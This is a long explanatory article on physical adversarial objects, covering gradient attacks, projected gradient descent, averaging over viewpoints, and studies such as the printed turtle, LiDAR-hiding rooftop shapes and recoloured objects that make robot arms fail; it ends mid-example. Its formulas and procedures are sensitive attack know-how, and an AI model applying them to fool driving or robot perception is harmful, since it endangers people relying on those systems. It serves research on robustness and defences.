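# How physical adversarial objects are kept perceptually close to the original

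## What a physical adversarial object is and what the constraint has to do

A physical adversarial object is a manufactured thing, such as a 3D print, a sticker or a printed garment, whose colours or shape an attacker has computed so that a machine-learning model misreads it while a person still recognises it. It is a kind of adversarial example, an input that someone has altered so that a model errs where a person would not. Most adversarial examples are image files, but a physical one has to reach the model through a camera or another sensor.

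The most recent cases involve robots. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recoloured objects that a robot arm had to handle in simulation, without changing their shape. The arm ran on OpenVLA, a model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements. It failed 24.1% of its tasks on average with ordinary objects, 31.1% with random colour noise on the object, and 88.1% with the colours *Tex3D* computed.

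To compute such colours, an algorithm starts with the original object and changes it in whatever way most increases the model's error, up to a limit meant to keep it close to the original. Researchers disagree about how to measure that closeness.

### How a gradient finds a damaging change

When engineers train a neural network, they score its mistakes with a number called the loss and compute the loss's gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each of the network's weights changes. An attacker holds the weights fixed and instead computes how fast the loss changes as each part of the input changes. For an image, this gives one number per pixel value. A positive number means that brightening that spot makes the model more wrong.

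Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line recipe:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $J$ the loss. The change $\eta$ raises or lowers every pixel value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction increases the loss. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store, was enough to change the label that a well-known network gave to a photograph.

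They explain that such a small change is enough because its effects add up across the image. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each of its $n$ values by a weight and adding the results. If the weights have average size $m$, changing each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.007$ the score rises by about 10.5. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

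*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave in an unusually non-linear way along the attack's direction, which counts against the linear explanation. The method still works because the gradient only needs to be accurate near the current input, and most later attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

### Why the attack needs a limit

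The gradient doesn't account for how people see the object. An attacker who wants a model to classify a mug as a bowl could keep following the gradient until the mug had become a bowl. The model would then be right, so the attack would have shown nothing.

People can see a different category in an image that has not been completely altered. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered animal photographs using gradients from networks that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked images to resist such attacks. Viewers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and picked one of nine categories. At the largest change that the experimenters had presumed harmless to human judgement, about 90% of the answers left the original category. When the changes were aimed at a particular wrong category, viewers chose it 60%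 of the time, against about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size from an ordinary network's gradients hardly affected people. In the examples in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019), large changes computed against robust classifiers look like the target class, but those computed against an ordinary classifier do not.

Limiting the size of a change does not by itself guarantee that people will still give the same answer, because the direction of the change matters too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) counts an altered image as misclassified when the model's label differs from the one a human gave the clean original, and openly assumes that a small change does not alter the true class. Most of the field makes the same assumption because a single attack may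 take ten thousand steps, and researchers can't ask a panel of viewers after each one. They have to use a formula instead.

### The general problem

Written for an object, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{x'} \; A\big(f(R(x'; c))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x', x) \le \varepsilon, \quad x' \in \mathcal{P}$$

- $x$ is the original object and $x'$ the altered one.
- $c$ stands for the conditions of viewing: where the camera is, how the light falls.
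- $R$ turns the object, under those conditions, into an image. It is either a real camera or a program that imitates one.
- $f$ is the model.
- $A$ is the attack's objective, a number that grows as the model gets closer to the error the attacker wants. For a specific wrong label it is usually the logarithm of the probability that the model gives that label; if any error will do, it can be the ordinary loss.
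- $d$ is the distance between the two objects, and $\varepsilon$, the bound, is the largest distance the attacker may use.
- $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of objects that someone could actually make.

The versions of $x'$ that satisfy both conditions form the feasible set. Almost all the disagreement is about $d$. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* that $d$ may stand for a limit on how much each pixel changes, for low visibility, or for keeping an image's meaning.

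*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) lists three physical limits in $\mathcal{P}$ for a decal on a vehicle's roof photographed from the air: the colours the printer can reproduce, the size of the flat panel, and the detail that survives at altitude. The decal has 256 colour cells across two metres, while one image pixel spans 5.6 centimetres. About seven cells therefore fall across each pixel, which averages out any pattern that fine before the model receives the image.

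Requiring that an object can be made is a much weaker constraint than requiring that it stay close to the original. *UniTexture* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) repainted a plate or a bowl in a simulated robot's workspace and restricted the paint only to valid colour values, which allowed any pattern, however far from the original colours. The robots' mean success rate fell from 90.0% to 48.4%.

### From the object to the prediction

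Graphics programs usually describe an object as a mesh, a set of points (vertices) joined into triangles, with a texture, the colours laid over the surface. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, set out how such a description becomes an image. The program works out which way each triangle faces, how much light it catches and what colour results, and then draws the visible triangles onto the image plane. For triangle $i$ the colour is

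$$p_i = t_i \Big(a + \sum_k \ell_k \max(u_k \cdot n_i,\, 0)\Big)$$

where $t_i$ is the surface colour, $a$ the background light, $\ell_k$ and $u_k$ the colour and direction of lamp $k$, and $n_i$ the direction in which the triangle faces. The model receives only the finished image.

An attacker who edits pixels needs access to the images between the camera and the model, and Xiao and colleagues point out that securing the camera blocks this access. Altering the object itself doesn't require that access, but it gives the attacker less freedom. In Dai and colleagues' setup, the attacker may repaint one object but may not alter the model, the instruction, the camera, the image processing or anything else in the scene. The attacker also can't change each pixel independently, because the same spot of paint appears at different positions and brightnesses as the camera moves, and is hidden when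 the camera is behind the object.

To use gradients, the attacker must compute how the objective changes with the object. The chain rule splits this into how the objective changes with each pixel and how each pixel changes with the object. A differentiable renderer computes the second part as well as drawing the image. The effect of colour is simple. If a triangle catches half the full light, darkening its paint by 0.2 darkens the image there by 0.1. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, used the fact that, for a fixed pose, every pixel is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant. They got the weights from an existing renderer and differentiated through the sum. Shape affects the image less directly, because moving a vertex tilts the neighbouring triangles, which changes $n_i$ and so the shading. Xiao and colleagues found the largest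 displacements on sharply curved parts near the camera, where a slight tilt alters the shading most.

Robot simulators generally do not provide these derivatives. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) worked around this by rendering the scene in the simulator, rendering the attacked object separately in a differentiable renderer, and pasting it into place. Chen and colleagues did much the same. If the lighting in the two renderers doesn't match, the attack can exploit the artifact. Dai and colleagues therefore first tuned the renderer's lights and materials until the unaltered object matched the simulator's version. Chen and colleagues ran the robot on unaltered objects with and without the second renderer, and its failure rate changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. In *UNDREAM*, Phute et al. (2025) describe how an attack weakens without such matching, because a patch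 (a printed region of limited area) looks different under realistic light and materials.

### Averaging over conditions

So far $c$ has been a single viewpoint under a single light. An object that works only there is of little use to an attacker, since people pick things up and cameras move. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, the method of Athalye and colleagues, replaces the single view with an average:

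$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[A(f(R(x'; c)))\big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is a range of conditions that the attacker chooses, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over draws from it. The program approximates this average by drawing a batch of conditions at each step, rendering the object under each, and following the mean gradient. For their printed objects, which include a turtle that a classifier mostly labels a rifle, Athalye and colleagues allowed any rotation, brightness from half to double, and errors of up to 30% in each colour channel to imitate a poor print. The object is not guaranteed to fool the classifier under conditions outside the chosen range.

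A wider range of viewing conditions generally requires a larger change to the object. Colours that mislead the model from the front may have no effect from the side, or may even help the model, so gradients from different views partly cancel and optimisation keeps only a pattern that works from most views. The best pattern also depends on distance. Lee and colleagues observe that only coarse features are distinguishable from far away, while fine detail becomes useful close up, and that optimising for all distances at once weakens the attack.

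The available figures are consistent with this, though none isolates the effect cleanly. Athalye and colleagues report an average colour change per pixel about a hundred times larger for 3D objects seen from any angle than for flat images under modest rotation and rescaling. The experiments also differed in subjects and settings, so the factor of a hundred is only a rough guide. Xiao and colleagues instead measured how often a shape optimised over five views produced the intended error in unseen views from the same band. The rate was 67% for a 15-degree band and 28% for a 60-degree band. Optimising over fifteen views raised these rates to 79% and 48%.

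An attacker needs a bigger change to fool a model in the real world, but a bigger change is more likely to alter what people see. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of a cat picture altered so that models label it a computer even after it is rotated and rescaled. The altered picture had also begun to show computer-like features to people.

### Recognisable, unnoticed, natural

"Close to the original" can mean three things. Take a white enamel camping mug that has been altered. Recognisability is whether people still call it a mug. Noticeability is whether they can tell that someone has altered it. Naturalness is whether it looks ordinary to a person who never saw the original.

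If the mug is repainted an even green, its owner will notice at once, but a guest will see an ordinary green mug. Even the owner may miss a shallow dent, and dents are normal on enamel mugs. If the mug is covered in stickers, the change is obvious, and whether it looks natural depends on whether the stickers show national parks or dense coloured static. After any of these changes it is still clearly a mug, and it would stop being one only if it were hammered out of shape.

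Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, similarly distinguish between changes that nobody can detect, changes that preserve the content, and inputs that merely arouse no suspicion. They looked for a real system whose attacker would strictly need an undetectable change and found no compelling case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can use conspicuous stickers, put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Gilmer and colleagues concede that subtlety has some value, since an unnoticed attack can keep working for longer.

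Each property also needs its own test, because results for one do not carry over to another. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), viewers picked out altered images more than half the time once the bound reached 4/255 of the brightness range, and over 80% of the time at 8/255. Chen and colleagues describe some of their altered textures as nearly imperceptible, yet the tightest bound they tried was 16/255. The two are not strictly comparable, since a smooth recolouring of a surface may be harder to spot than pixel-by-pixel noise, but the description still needs to be tested with viewers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, found 20 papers that called their physical attacks natural or stealthy, 11 of which contained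 no experiment to support the claim.

Researchers have proposed constraining four different things. Some limit changes to the object itself, so that no patch of colour or vertex position may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Others limit the difference between images of the original and altered objects, because a viewer sees an object only under some light and from some angle. Those who alter shape often try to preserve the surface's smoothness and curvature, since a small displacement in the wrong place can leave a visible spike. The most permissive constraint requires only that the finished object look plausible in its surroundings, even if it is not close to any original.

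## The case for bounding the change in the object's own measurements

The most direct limit applies to the colour values of the texture and the coordinates of the vertices in the object's design file. For the enamel mug, the rule might be that no colour value may change by more than 8/255 of its range, or that no vertex may move more than 2.5 mm. Anyone with the original and altered files can check this by subtracting one from the other, without a camera, a panel of viewers or assumptions about the lighting.

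An explicit bound also lets researchers compare attacks on equal terms and train models against every change it allows, and the algorithm that enforces it is short and exact.

### Measuring the change

Let $\delta = x' - x$ be the list of all the changes. Most researchers measure its size with one of two norms:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

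The L2 norm of a change is its straight-line length. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, so bounding it by $\varepsilon$ lets every number in the file change by up to $\varepsilon$.

Suppose an attack moves one vertex by (3, 4, 0) mm and the bound is 2.5 mm. Under an L2 bound, the algorithm halves the move to (1.5, 2, 0) because its length is 5 mm, twice the bound. Under an L∞ bound, it limits each coordinate to 2.5 mm separately, which gives (2.5, 2.5, 0) and leaves the vertex 3.5 mm from its start. A vertex moved 2.5 mm along all three axes would end up 4.3 mm away.

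The L∞ result also depends on how the designer oriented the axes. If the first axis had pointed along the displacement, the same move would have been (5, 0, 0) and the algorithm would have cut it to (2.5, 0, 0). The L2 length is the same whichever way the axes point, so L2 is the more natural choice for positions. Colours have fixed red, green and blue axes, so the problem doesn't arise in the same way.

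Using L2 also means choosing whether to limit each vertex separately or the whole list at once. In a mesh of 162 vertices, moving every vertex by 1 mm gives a total L2 change of about 12.7 mm. A limit of that size on the whole list would also let an attacker pull one vertex out into a 12.7 mm spike and leave the other 161 in place.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, alternates between strengthening the attack and restoring the limit:

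1. Start from the original object, or from a random version within the bound.
2. Render the object, run the model on the image, and compute the gradient of the attack's objective with respect to each number in the object's file.
3. Change every number by a small step in the direction that raises the objective.
4. If the result breaks the limit, project it, meaning move it to the nearest version that obeys the limit.
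5. Repeat from the second step.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the loop for images as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the projection. Without $\Pi$, and with a single step of size $\varepsilon$, this is the one-line recipe of Goodfellow and colleagues.

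For both norms the projection is a simple formula, and *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) sets the two side by side:

$$\text{L∞:}\quad \delta_i \leftarrow \min(\varepsilon, \max(-\varepsilon, \delta_i)) \qquad\qquad \text{L2:}\quad \delta \leftarrow \min\Big(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\Big)\,\delta$$

The first formula clips each number to its own interval. The second shrinks any change longer than $\varepsilon$ to length $\varepsilon$ and leaves shorter ones alone. Both return the nearest permitted point. Under L∞, each number can be treated separately, and the nearest permitted value for a number outside its interval is the end it overshot. Under L2, the permitted points form a ball, and for a point outside the ball, the nearest one lies on the line to the centre. Colour values must also stay between 0 and 1, which researchers call a box constraint. The projection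 is again a clip: $x'_i \leftarrow \min(1, \max(0, x'_i))$.

All of this takes one pass through the numbers, which is very little computation compared with rendering the object and running a neural network. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out that for most other distances the projection has no known formula, so existing PGD methods do not apply. They also note that RobustBench, a popular public ranking of robust models, has tables only for L2 and L∞. That is probably partly because these two distances are convenient to use.

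### Several limits at once

A texture has to satisfy both a distance bound and the box. With L∞ this is no harder than satisfying one of them, because each condition restricts every number to an interval, and the overlap of two intervals is also an interval. If a colour value starts at 0.98 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, it may lie anywhere from 0.93 to 1, and one clip enforces both conditions. The clipping step in standard attack code is therefore an exact projection, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains.

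With L2, the order of clipping and shrinking matters. Take two colour values, 0.9 and 0.5, a bound of 0.2 and a proposed change of (0.3, 0.2). The first value can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches the maximum. Clipping to the box gives (0.1, 0.2), which is slightly too long, and shrinking that gives about (0.089, 0.179). This result satisfies both limits, but the permitted change nearest to the proposed one is (0.1, 0.173). Liang and colleagues accept the small error because this order guarantees a permitted result. The reverse order gives (0.1, 0.111), which also satisfies both limits but leaves a quarter of the allowed length unused.

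The loss can be much larger under the L1 norm, the sum of all the absolute changes. L1 attacks tend to put large changes on a few pixels. *Mind the box* (2021) analyses algorithms that enforce the L1 bound first and then clip to the box. Clipping cuts those large changes without redistributing the amount removed, so the result can land far inside the bound. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, exactly enforce an L1 total, a cap on each individual change, and the box. Their algorithm subtracts the same amount from the size of every change, clips each to its interval, and searches for the amount that makes the total fit. Applying this projection at every step preserved up to 88 percentage points more attack success than clipping a finished attack to the same cap, so a careless projection can make a model look much safer than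 it is.

Constraints on physical objects are less regular. If a printer can produce only certain colours, replacing a colour with the nearest printable one may move it back outside the distance bound, so the algorithm has to search for a colour that is both printable and within the bound.

### Comparing attacks and training defences

Once researchers agree on $\varepsilon$, nobody can raise a success rate simply by allowing a bigger change. A defender can also train against the whole set of permitted changes. Mądry and colleagues call this set $S$ and train the network's weights $\theta$ to solve

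$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a permitted change, and the outer minimum adjusts the network to make that loss as small as possible. If the highest loss within $S$, the set of permitted changes, is small for an image, no permitted change to that image will fool the network. Stating this guarantee requires defining $S$ first. Against the strongest attacks tried, the best networks trained this way still classified over 89% of handwritten digits correctly, and 46% of small colour photographs from a harder dataset.

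The guarantee depends on finding the worst change, and PGD may miss it. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence, though not proof, that gradient attacks rarely miss a much worse change. Liang and colleagues later found that AutoAttack, a standard testing package, often stopped searching too early at its default number of steps.

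### Printed photographs

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether small bounded changes to an image still fool a classifier after printing. They altered photographs under L∞ bounds of 2 to 16 out of 255 and printed them on an office printer. They then photographed the pages with a hand-held phone under ordinary indoor light, cropped the photos to the printed pictures and ran the Inception v3 image classifier on them. Each condition used 102 randomly chosen images, with unaltered prints as a control.

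They compared three ways of computing the change: a single step, repeated small steps towards any error, and repeated small steps towards the class that the network considered least likely. At the largest bound, the classifier labelled these shares correctly:

| Method | Unaltered, photographed | Altered, photographed | Altered, original file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 79.8% | 36.4% | 36.3% |
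| Repeated steps, any error | 72.9% | 49.0% | 28.4% |
| Repeated steps, least likely class | 71.1% | 60.0% | 1.0% |

The attack that used repeated steps was the most effective on digital files but the least effective once the pictures were printed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps find subtler patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily. Smaller bounds also weakened the printed attack. With a single step and a bound of 2, the network's accuracy was 54.5% on altered prints, against 65.7% on unaltered ones. The attack works better when the attacker can choose the picture. When the researchers kept only pictures whose single-step versions had already fooled the network confidently as files, accuracy at the largest bound fell to 5.1%, against 81.8% for the unaltered prints.

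They stopped at 16 because they thought people would see such changes as slight noise, if at all. That was their own impression, and viewers in the human trials described earlier usually spotted changes half that size.

None of these attacks took the printer into account. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the experiment but printed and photographed the pictures after every step. They computed the loss from the photograph and applied the resulting gradient to the file as if printing had changed nothing. This works because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it on paper, so the direction of the step stays right. With a bound of 4 out of 255, the classifier got none of six photographed pictures right. It got three right when the attack ignored the printer and five when the pictures were unaltered. Six pictures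 are very few, but the result suggests that an attack on a flat print seen from the front can succeed within a tight bound. Most physical attacks in the intervening years had given up such bounds. Xu and colleagues observe that these attacks instead allowed unlimited changes within part of the image, which often produced obvious or strange patterns.

### Shapes that hide things from LiDAR

A LiDAR sensor fires laser pulses and times their return to produce a cloud of points on the surrounding surfaces. Colour hardly affects the timing, so an attacker has to change an object's shape, and the bound limits how far the object's vertices can move.

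In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) started from cubes with edges of 50 or 75 cm and tried to hide them from Apollo, Baidu's self-driving platform. They added a penalty to the objective, with a weight of 0.003, that grew with each vertex's squared displacement and with the differences between neighbouring vertices. The penalty discouraged large displacements, but they set no maximum. In simulation, Apollo missed the smaller object in 32 of 45 placements and the larger in 23 of 45.

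They then 3D-printed an object at full size, put it on a road and drove a LiDAR-equipped car past it. Apollo detected the object in none of 36 frames, compared with 12 of 18 for a plain box of the same size. Successive frames of a drive look much alike, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of separate trials, but the gap in detection rates is wide.

Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, placed an object on a car's roof to make a detector miss the whole car. They began with a sphere of 162 vertices, stretched to fit a box 1.4 m wide and 1 m high. Every vertex had to stay in the box, which they enforced through the formula for its position instead of by clipping. The whole object could also slide up to 10 cm horizontally. When they simulated the object in recorded street scenes, it hid 77.3% of the cars that the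 PIXOR detector had found without it, and 32.3% of those that PointRCNN had found.

These limits keep the object small enough for a roof, but they barely constrain its appearance, since a vertex can move by tens of centimetres without leaving the box. Even a tight bound around the sphere would only guarantee something like a dented ball. Staying close to the starting shape helps a viewer recognise the object only if that shape was a recognisable thing that belongs where the object is placed.

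Tu and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that started from the kinds of furniture and sports equipment that people tie to their cars. The objects were between 1.3 and 3.5 m long, and no vertex could move more than 3 cm. The table gives the share of cars that PIXOR stopped detecting.

| Object on the roof | Unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% |
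| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% |
| Bike | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% |

This is the best evidence for a bound on vertex positions. The limit is strict, the object is something people can name, and the attack with the couch is nearly as strong as the one with the unconstrained shape. Some of the gain may come from moving the object rather than reshaping it, because the optimisation could also rotate it and slide it by up to 10 cm. Tu and colleagues say that people would recognise all six objects without doubt, but they checked this with a shape classifier, which still gave the right class, rather than with people.

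They also tested defences. After they retrained PIXOR on scenes with random shapes on the roofs, newly computed free shapes hid 14.4% of cars. Training against attacks computed during the process lowered this to 10.8%, and the rate for the couch fell from 68.6% to 5.6%. Accuracy on ordinary scenes barely changed. Most of the improvement came from training on random shapes, so much of this defence did not depend on defining the set of attacks precisely.

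Studies of this kind have been hard to compare because they use different hardware and rarely share code. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, turned the rooftop experiment into a standard test with public code. They kept the sphere of 162 vertices, its dimensions and the 10 cm limit on sliding, which applies to the whole object rather than to single vertices. They measure what they call invisibility by the L2 norm of the vertices' changes from the starting sphere, the smoothness of the surface, the area seen from above, and the volume. The attack penalizes roughness but sets no maximum for any of these measures, so they can be used to compare how far two attacks departed from the sphere but don't limit that departure.

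Their success rate is the relative fall in the detector's average precision, a score that counts both missed and false detections, so it isn't comparable with the percentages of Tu and colleagues. In bird's-eye-view scoring, the PointPillars detector's score fell by 7.1% with a plain sphere on the roof, 12.2% with the older attack and up to 23.6% with the new one. The new attack also beat the plain sphere on the other four detectors. When the researchers moved the same objects into scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator, the plain sphere did as well as or slightly better than the optimised shapes on three of the five detectors, so the damage in those cases came from having something on the roof. For example, the sphere lowered SECOND's score by 43.9%, against 43.0% for the best optimised shape.

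The L2 distance from the sphere showed no clear relation to success. The other three measures also showed none when the attack targeted the detector it had been computed for, but a larger area seen from above helped an object fool other detectors.

Cheng and colleagues 3D-printed one of their objects, put it on a small car and scanned it with a real LiDAR. They present this as a demonstration that the attack carries over to the physical world. They left physical trials out of the formal test because such trials are expensive and have no standard set-up. They also concede that size limits and smoothness do not adequately capture whether an object is physically feasible.

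Later work has moved away from deformed spheres. *OBJVanish* (2025) criticises earlier attacks for using meshes that represent nothing in particular, and alters models of pedestrians instead. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) tested full-size prototypes with a real LiDAR. One made PointPillars miss a car from behind but not from the side. The researchers 3D-printed their optimised shapes only at 1:35 scale, which confirmed that the shapes could be printed.

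### Equal numbers, different appearances

Sliding a mug 3 mm along a table moves every vertex 3 mm but leaves the mug looking the same. Pushing every second vertex 3 mm outwards and the others 3 mm inwards crumples its surface. Both changes have the same L2 norm, even though only the second visibly alters the mug. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) raises this objection for images, where a slight rotation is almost invisible but produces a large distance, while erasing a few important edges produces a small distance but can change what people see. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) concludes that closeness in such a norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

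Researchers can fix some of this by adding limits. Tu and colleagues set separate limits on the movement of the whole object and the movement of its vertices. Shirian and colleagues kept the L1 total fixed and capped each change at 32/255 or less. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, the capped attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, even though the largest single change fell by 80%. In some tests the altered images also came closer to the originals by LPIPS, a formula meant to match how different two images look. The same L1 total therefore allows attacks that look quite different, and a second limit can exclude the harsher ones with little loss of attack success.

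Supporters of norm bounds can accept the objection. Mądry and colleagues chose L∞ as a natural starting point and named better measures of perceptual similarity as an important direction for research. Supporters argue that nobody can say what a defence protects against without a stated set of attacks. Even a flawed set, if everyone uses it, lets one group check and improve on another's result. If each group decides how much change to allow, a higher success rate may only reflect a bigger change.

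This argument is convincing for comparing models, provided that researchers agree on how to measure the change as well as on $\varepsilon$. If every vertex of a sphere moves 3 mm, the total L2 change is 38 mm on a mesh of 162 vertices and 76 mm on one of 642, although the physical change is essentially the same. Cheng and colleagues used meshes of both sizes. Limiting how far each vertex can move avoids this problem. But agreeing on a limit does not show that people will overlook the change, although Xu and colleagues call their altered prints imperceptible based on a small L∞ bound and sample photographs.

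## The case for bounding the change a viewer sees

A black square painted on the underside of an enamel mug is hidden from everyone at the table, while a faint grey smudge on the side is in plain view. The square is the larger change in the mug's texture file, so a bound on colour values can forbid it and allow the smudge. The alternative is to measure the change after rendering. A program draws the original and the altered mug from the same viewpoint in the same light, then uses the distance between the two pictures as the distance between the objects.

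As long as the view and the shape stay fixed, rendering is the weighted sum described earlier, $R(x;c) = M_c x + b_c$, where $M_c$ holds the weights and $b_c$ the constants. Subtracting one picture from the other gives

$$R(x';c) - R(x;c) = M_c\,(x' - x)$$

The background cancels out, and each change in the texture counts only as much as it alters the picture. If a cell of grey paint fills 400 pixels when it faces the camera, changing it by 0.1 in full light produces an L2 distance of 2 between the pictures (0.1 × √400). If the mug turns until the cell fills only 100 pixels, the distance is 1. Halving the light as well reduces it to 0.5, and once the cell is out of sight, the distance is 0.

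Comparing rendered images also avoids the problem that the same change has a larger L2 norm on a finer mesh, since both meshes look almost the same when rendered. Colour and shape are measured in different units, but changes to either one change the pixels, so a single bound can cover an attack that alters both.

### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues made this argument in 2017, in the same work that introduced averaging over sampled views. They defined the distance between two textures as the average distance between their renderings:

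$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[d\big(R(x';c),\, R(x;c)\big)\big]$$

Each draw of $c$ applies to both objects, so a dim lamp or a noisy camera does not count as part of the attacker's change.

For $d$ they used the L2 distance in CIELAB, a colour system that the International Commission on Illumination published in 1976. CIELAB describes a colour by its lightness $L^*$, its position between green and red $a^*$, and its position between blue and yellow $b^*$. The difference between two colours is the straight-line distance

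$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2 + (\Delta a^*)^2 + (\Delta b^*)^2}$$

The commission wanted equal distances between colors to look equally different, but equal distances in red, green and blue values can look unequal. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, show this with a bright green square. Random noise of up to 15 levels out of 255 is visible when added to the green channel but invisible when added to the blue channel.

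The attack then searched for the texture that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log P(y_t \mid R(x';c)) - \lambda\,\|\mathrm{LAB}(R(x';c)) - \mathrm{LAB}(R(x;c))\|_2\big]$$

where $y_t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants and $\lambda$ sets the price of visible change. This is a penalty, so no fixed limit stops the texture from changing a lot if that makes the wrong label likely enough.

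The sampled conditions differed between the three experiments. Colour and brightness values run from 0 to 1.

| | Flat images | Simulated objects | Printed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | up to 22.5° either way | any | any |
| Size or distance | scale 0.9 to 1.4 | camera at 2.5 to 3.0 units | camera at 2.5 to 3.0 units |
| Background | – | plain, black-grey to white | plain, black-grey to white |
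| Brightness | ±0.05 | – | ±0.15, and × 0.5 to 2 |
| Error in each colour channel | – | – | ±0.15, and × 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Camera noise (standard deviation) | up to 0.1 | – | up to 0.1 |

Colours varied from one 3D print to the next. A red value of 0.6 in the file could come out as anything from about 0.3 to above 0.9. Athalye and colleagues expected that a more accurate printer would have let them use smaller changes.

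They chose the wrong labels at random and attacked Inception v3, the same classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had used for printed photographs.

| Test | Attacker's label | Correct label | Correct label, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, 1,000 sampled views of each | 96.4% | 0.9% | 70.0% |
| 200 simulated object and target pairs, 100 views of each | 83.4% | 1.1% | 68.8% |
| Printed turtle as a rifle, 100 photographs | 82% | 2% | 100% |
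| Printed baseball as an espresso, 100 photographs | 59% | 10% | 100% |

The 200 pairs came from ten models, including a barrel, a sofa and a teddy bear, with twenty target labels each. Most of these textures worked from nearly every angle, but a minority did badly and lowered the average. When the classifier didn't give the attacker's target label, it seldom gave the correct one either. It often gave a label related to the target, such as revolver or holster for the turtle and coffee for the baseball.

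The researchers photographed the two prints while walking around them. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, although labsix's announcement, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), reports that this happened "at every viewpoint". The effect is still very large, since the classifier never labelled an ordinary turtle a rifle. It is less certain how far the effect extends to other objects, because the physical evidence consists of two prints and the second did noticeably worse.

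The mean distance per pixel was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ for the flat images and 5.9 × 10⁻³ for the simulated objects. This is the hundredfold gap mentioned earlier, and the objects still had a success rate 13 percentage points lower. The extra change needed to cover every viewpoint could be larger or smaller than this gap. The plain background around a simulated object contributes no difference, which lowers the object's average. But the flat images all had the same $\lambda$, whereas the researchers tried four values for each simulated object and say they kept the smallest that still reached about 90% success. A smaller $\lambda$ penalises visible change less, so choosing the smallest tends to produce larger changes than the attack needed.

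The distances are hard to interpret. The smallest CIELAB difference people can see is about 2.3, and the reported 0.0059 is several hundred times smaller. Yet Athalye and colleagues concede that some of their changes are noticeable, so the figure is probably not an ordinary average of colour differences, and only the ratio between the two experiments is very informative. They also state that every altered object remained identifiable as what it was, but they report no test with viewers.

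### One conspicuous view

Averaging over views creates a problem of its own. Suppose an attacker alters a mug under a rule that the average distance may not exceed 4, and five views give these distances:

| Front | Left | Right | Above | Underside | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 3 |

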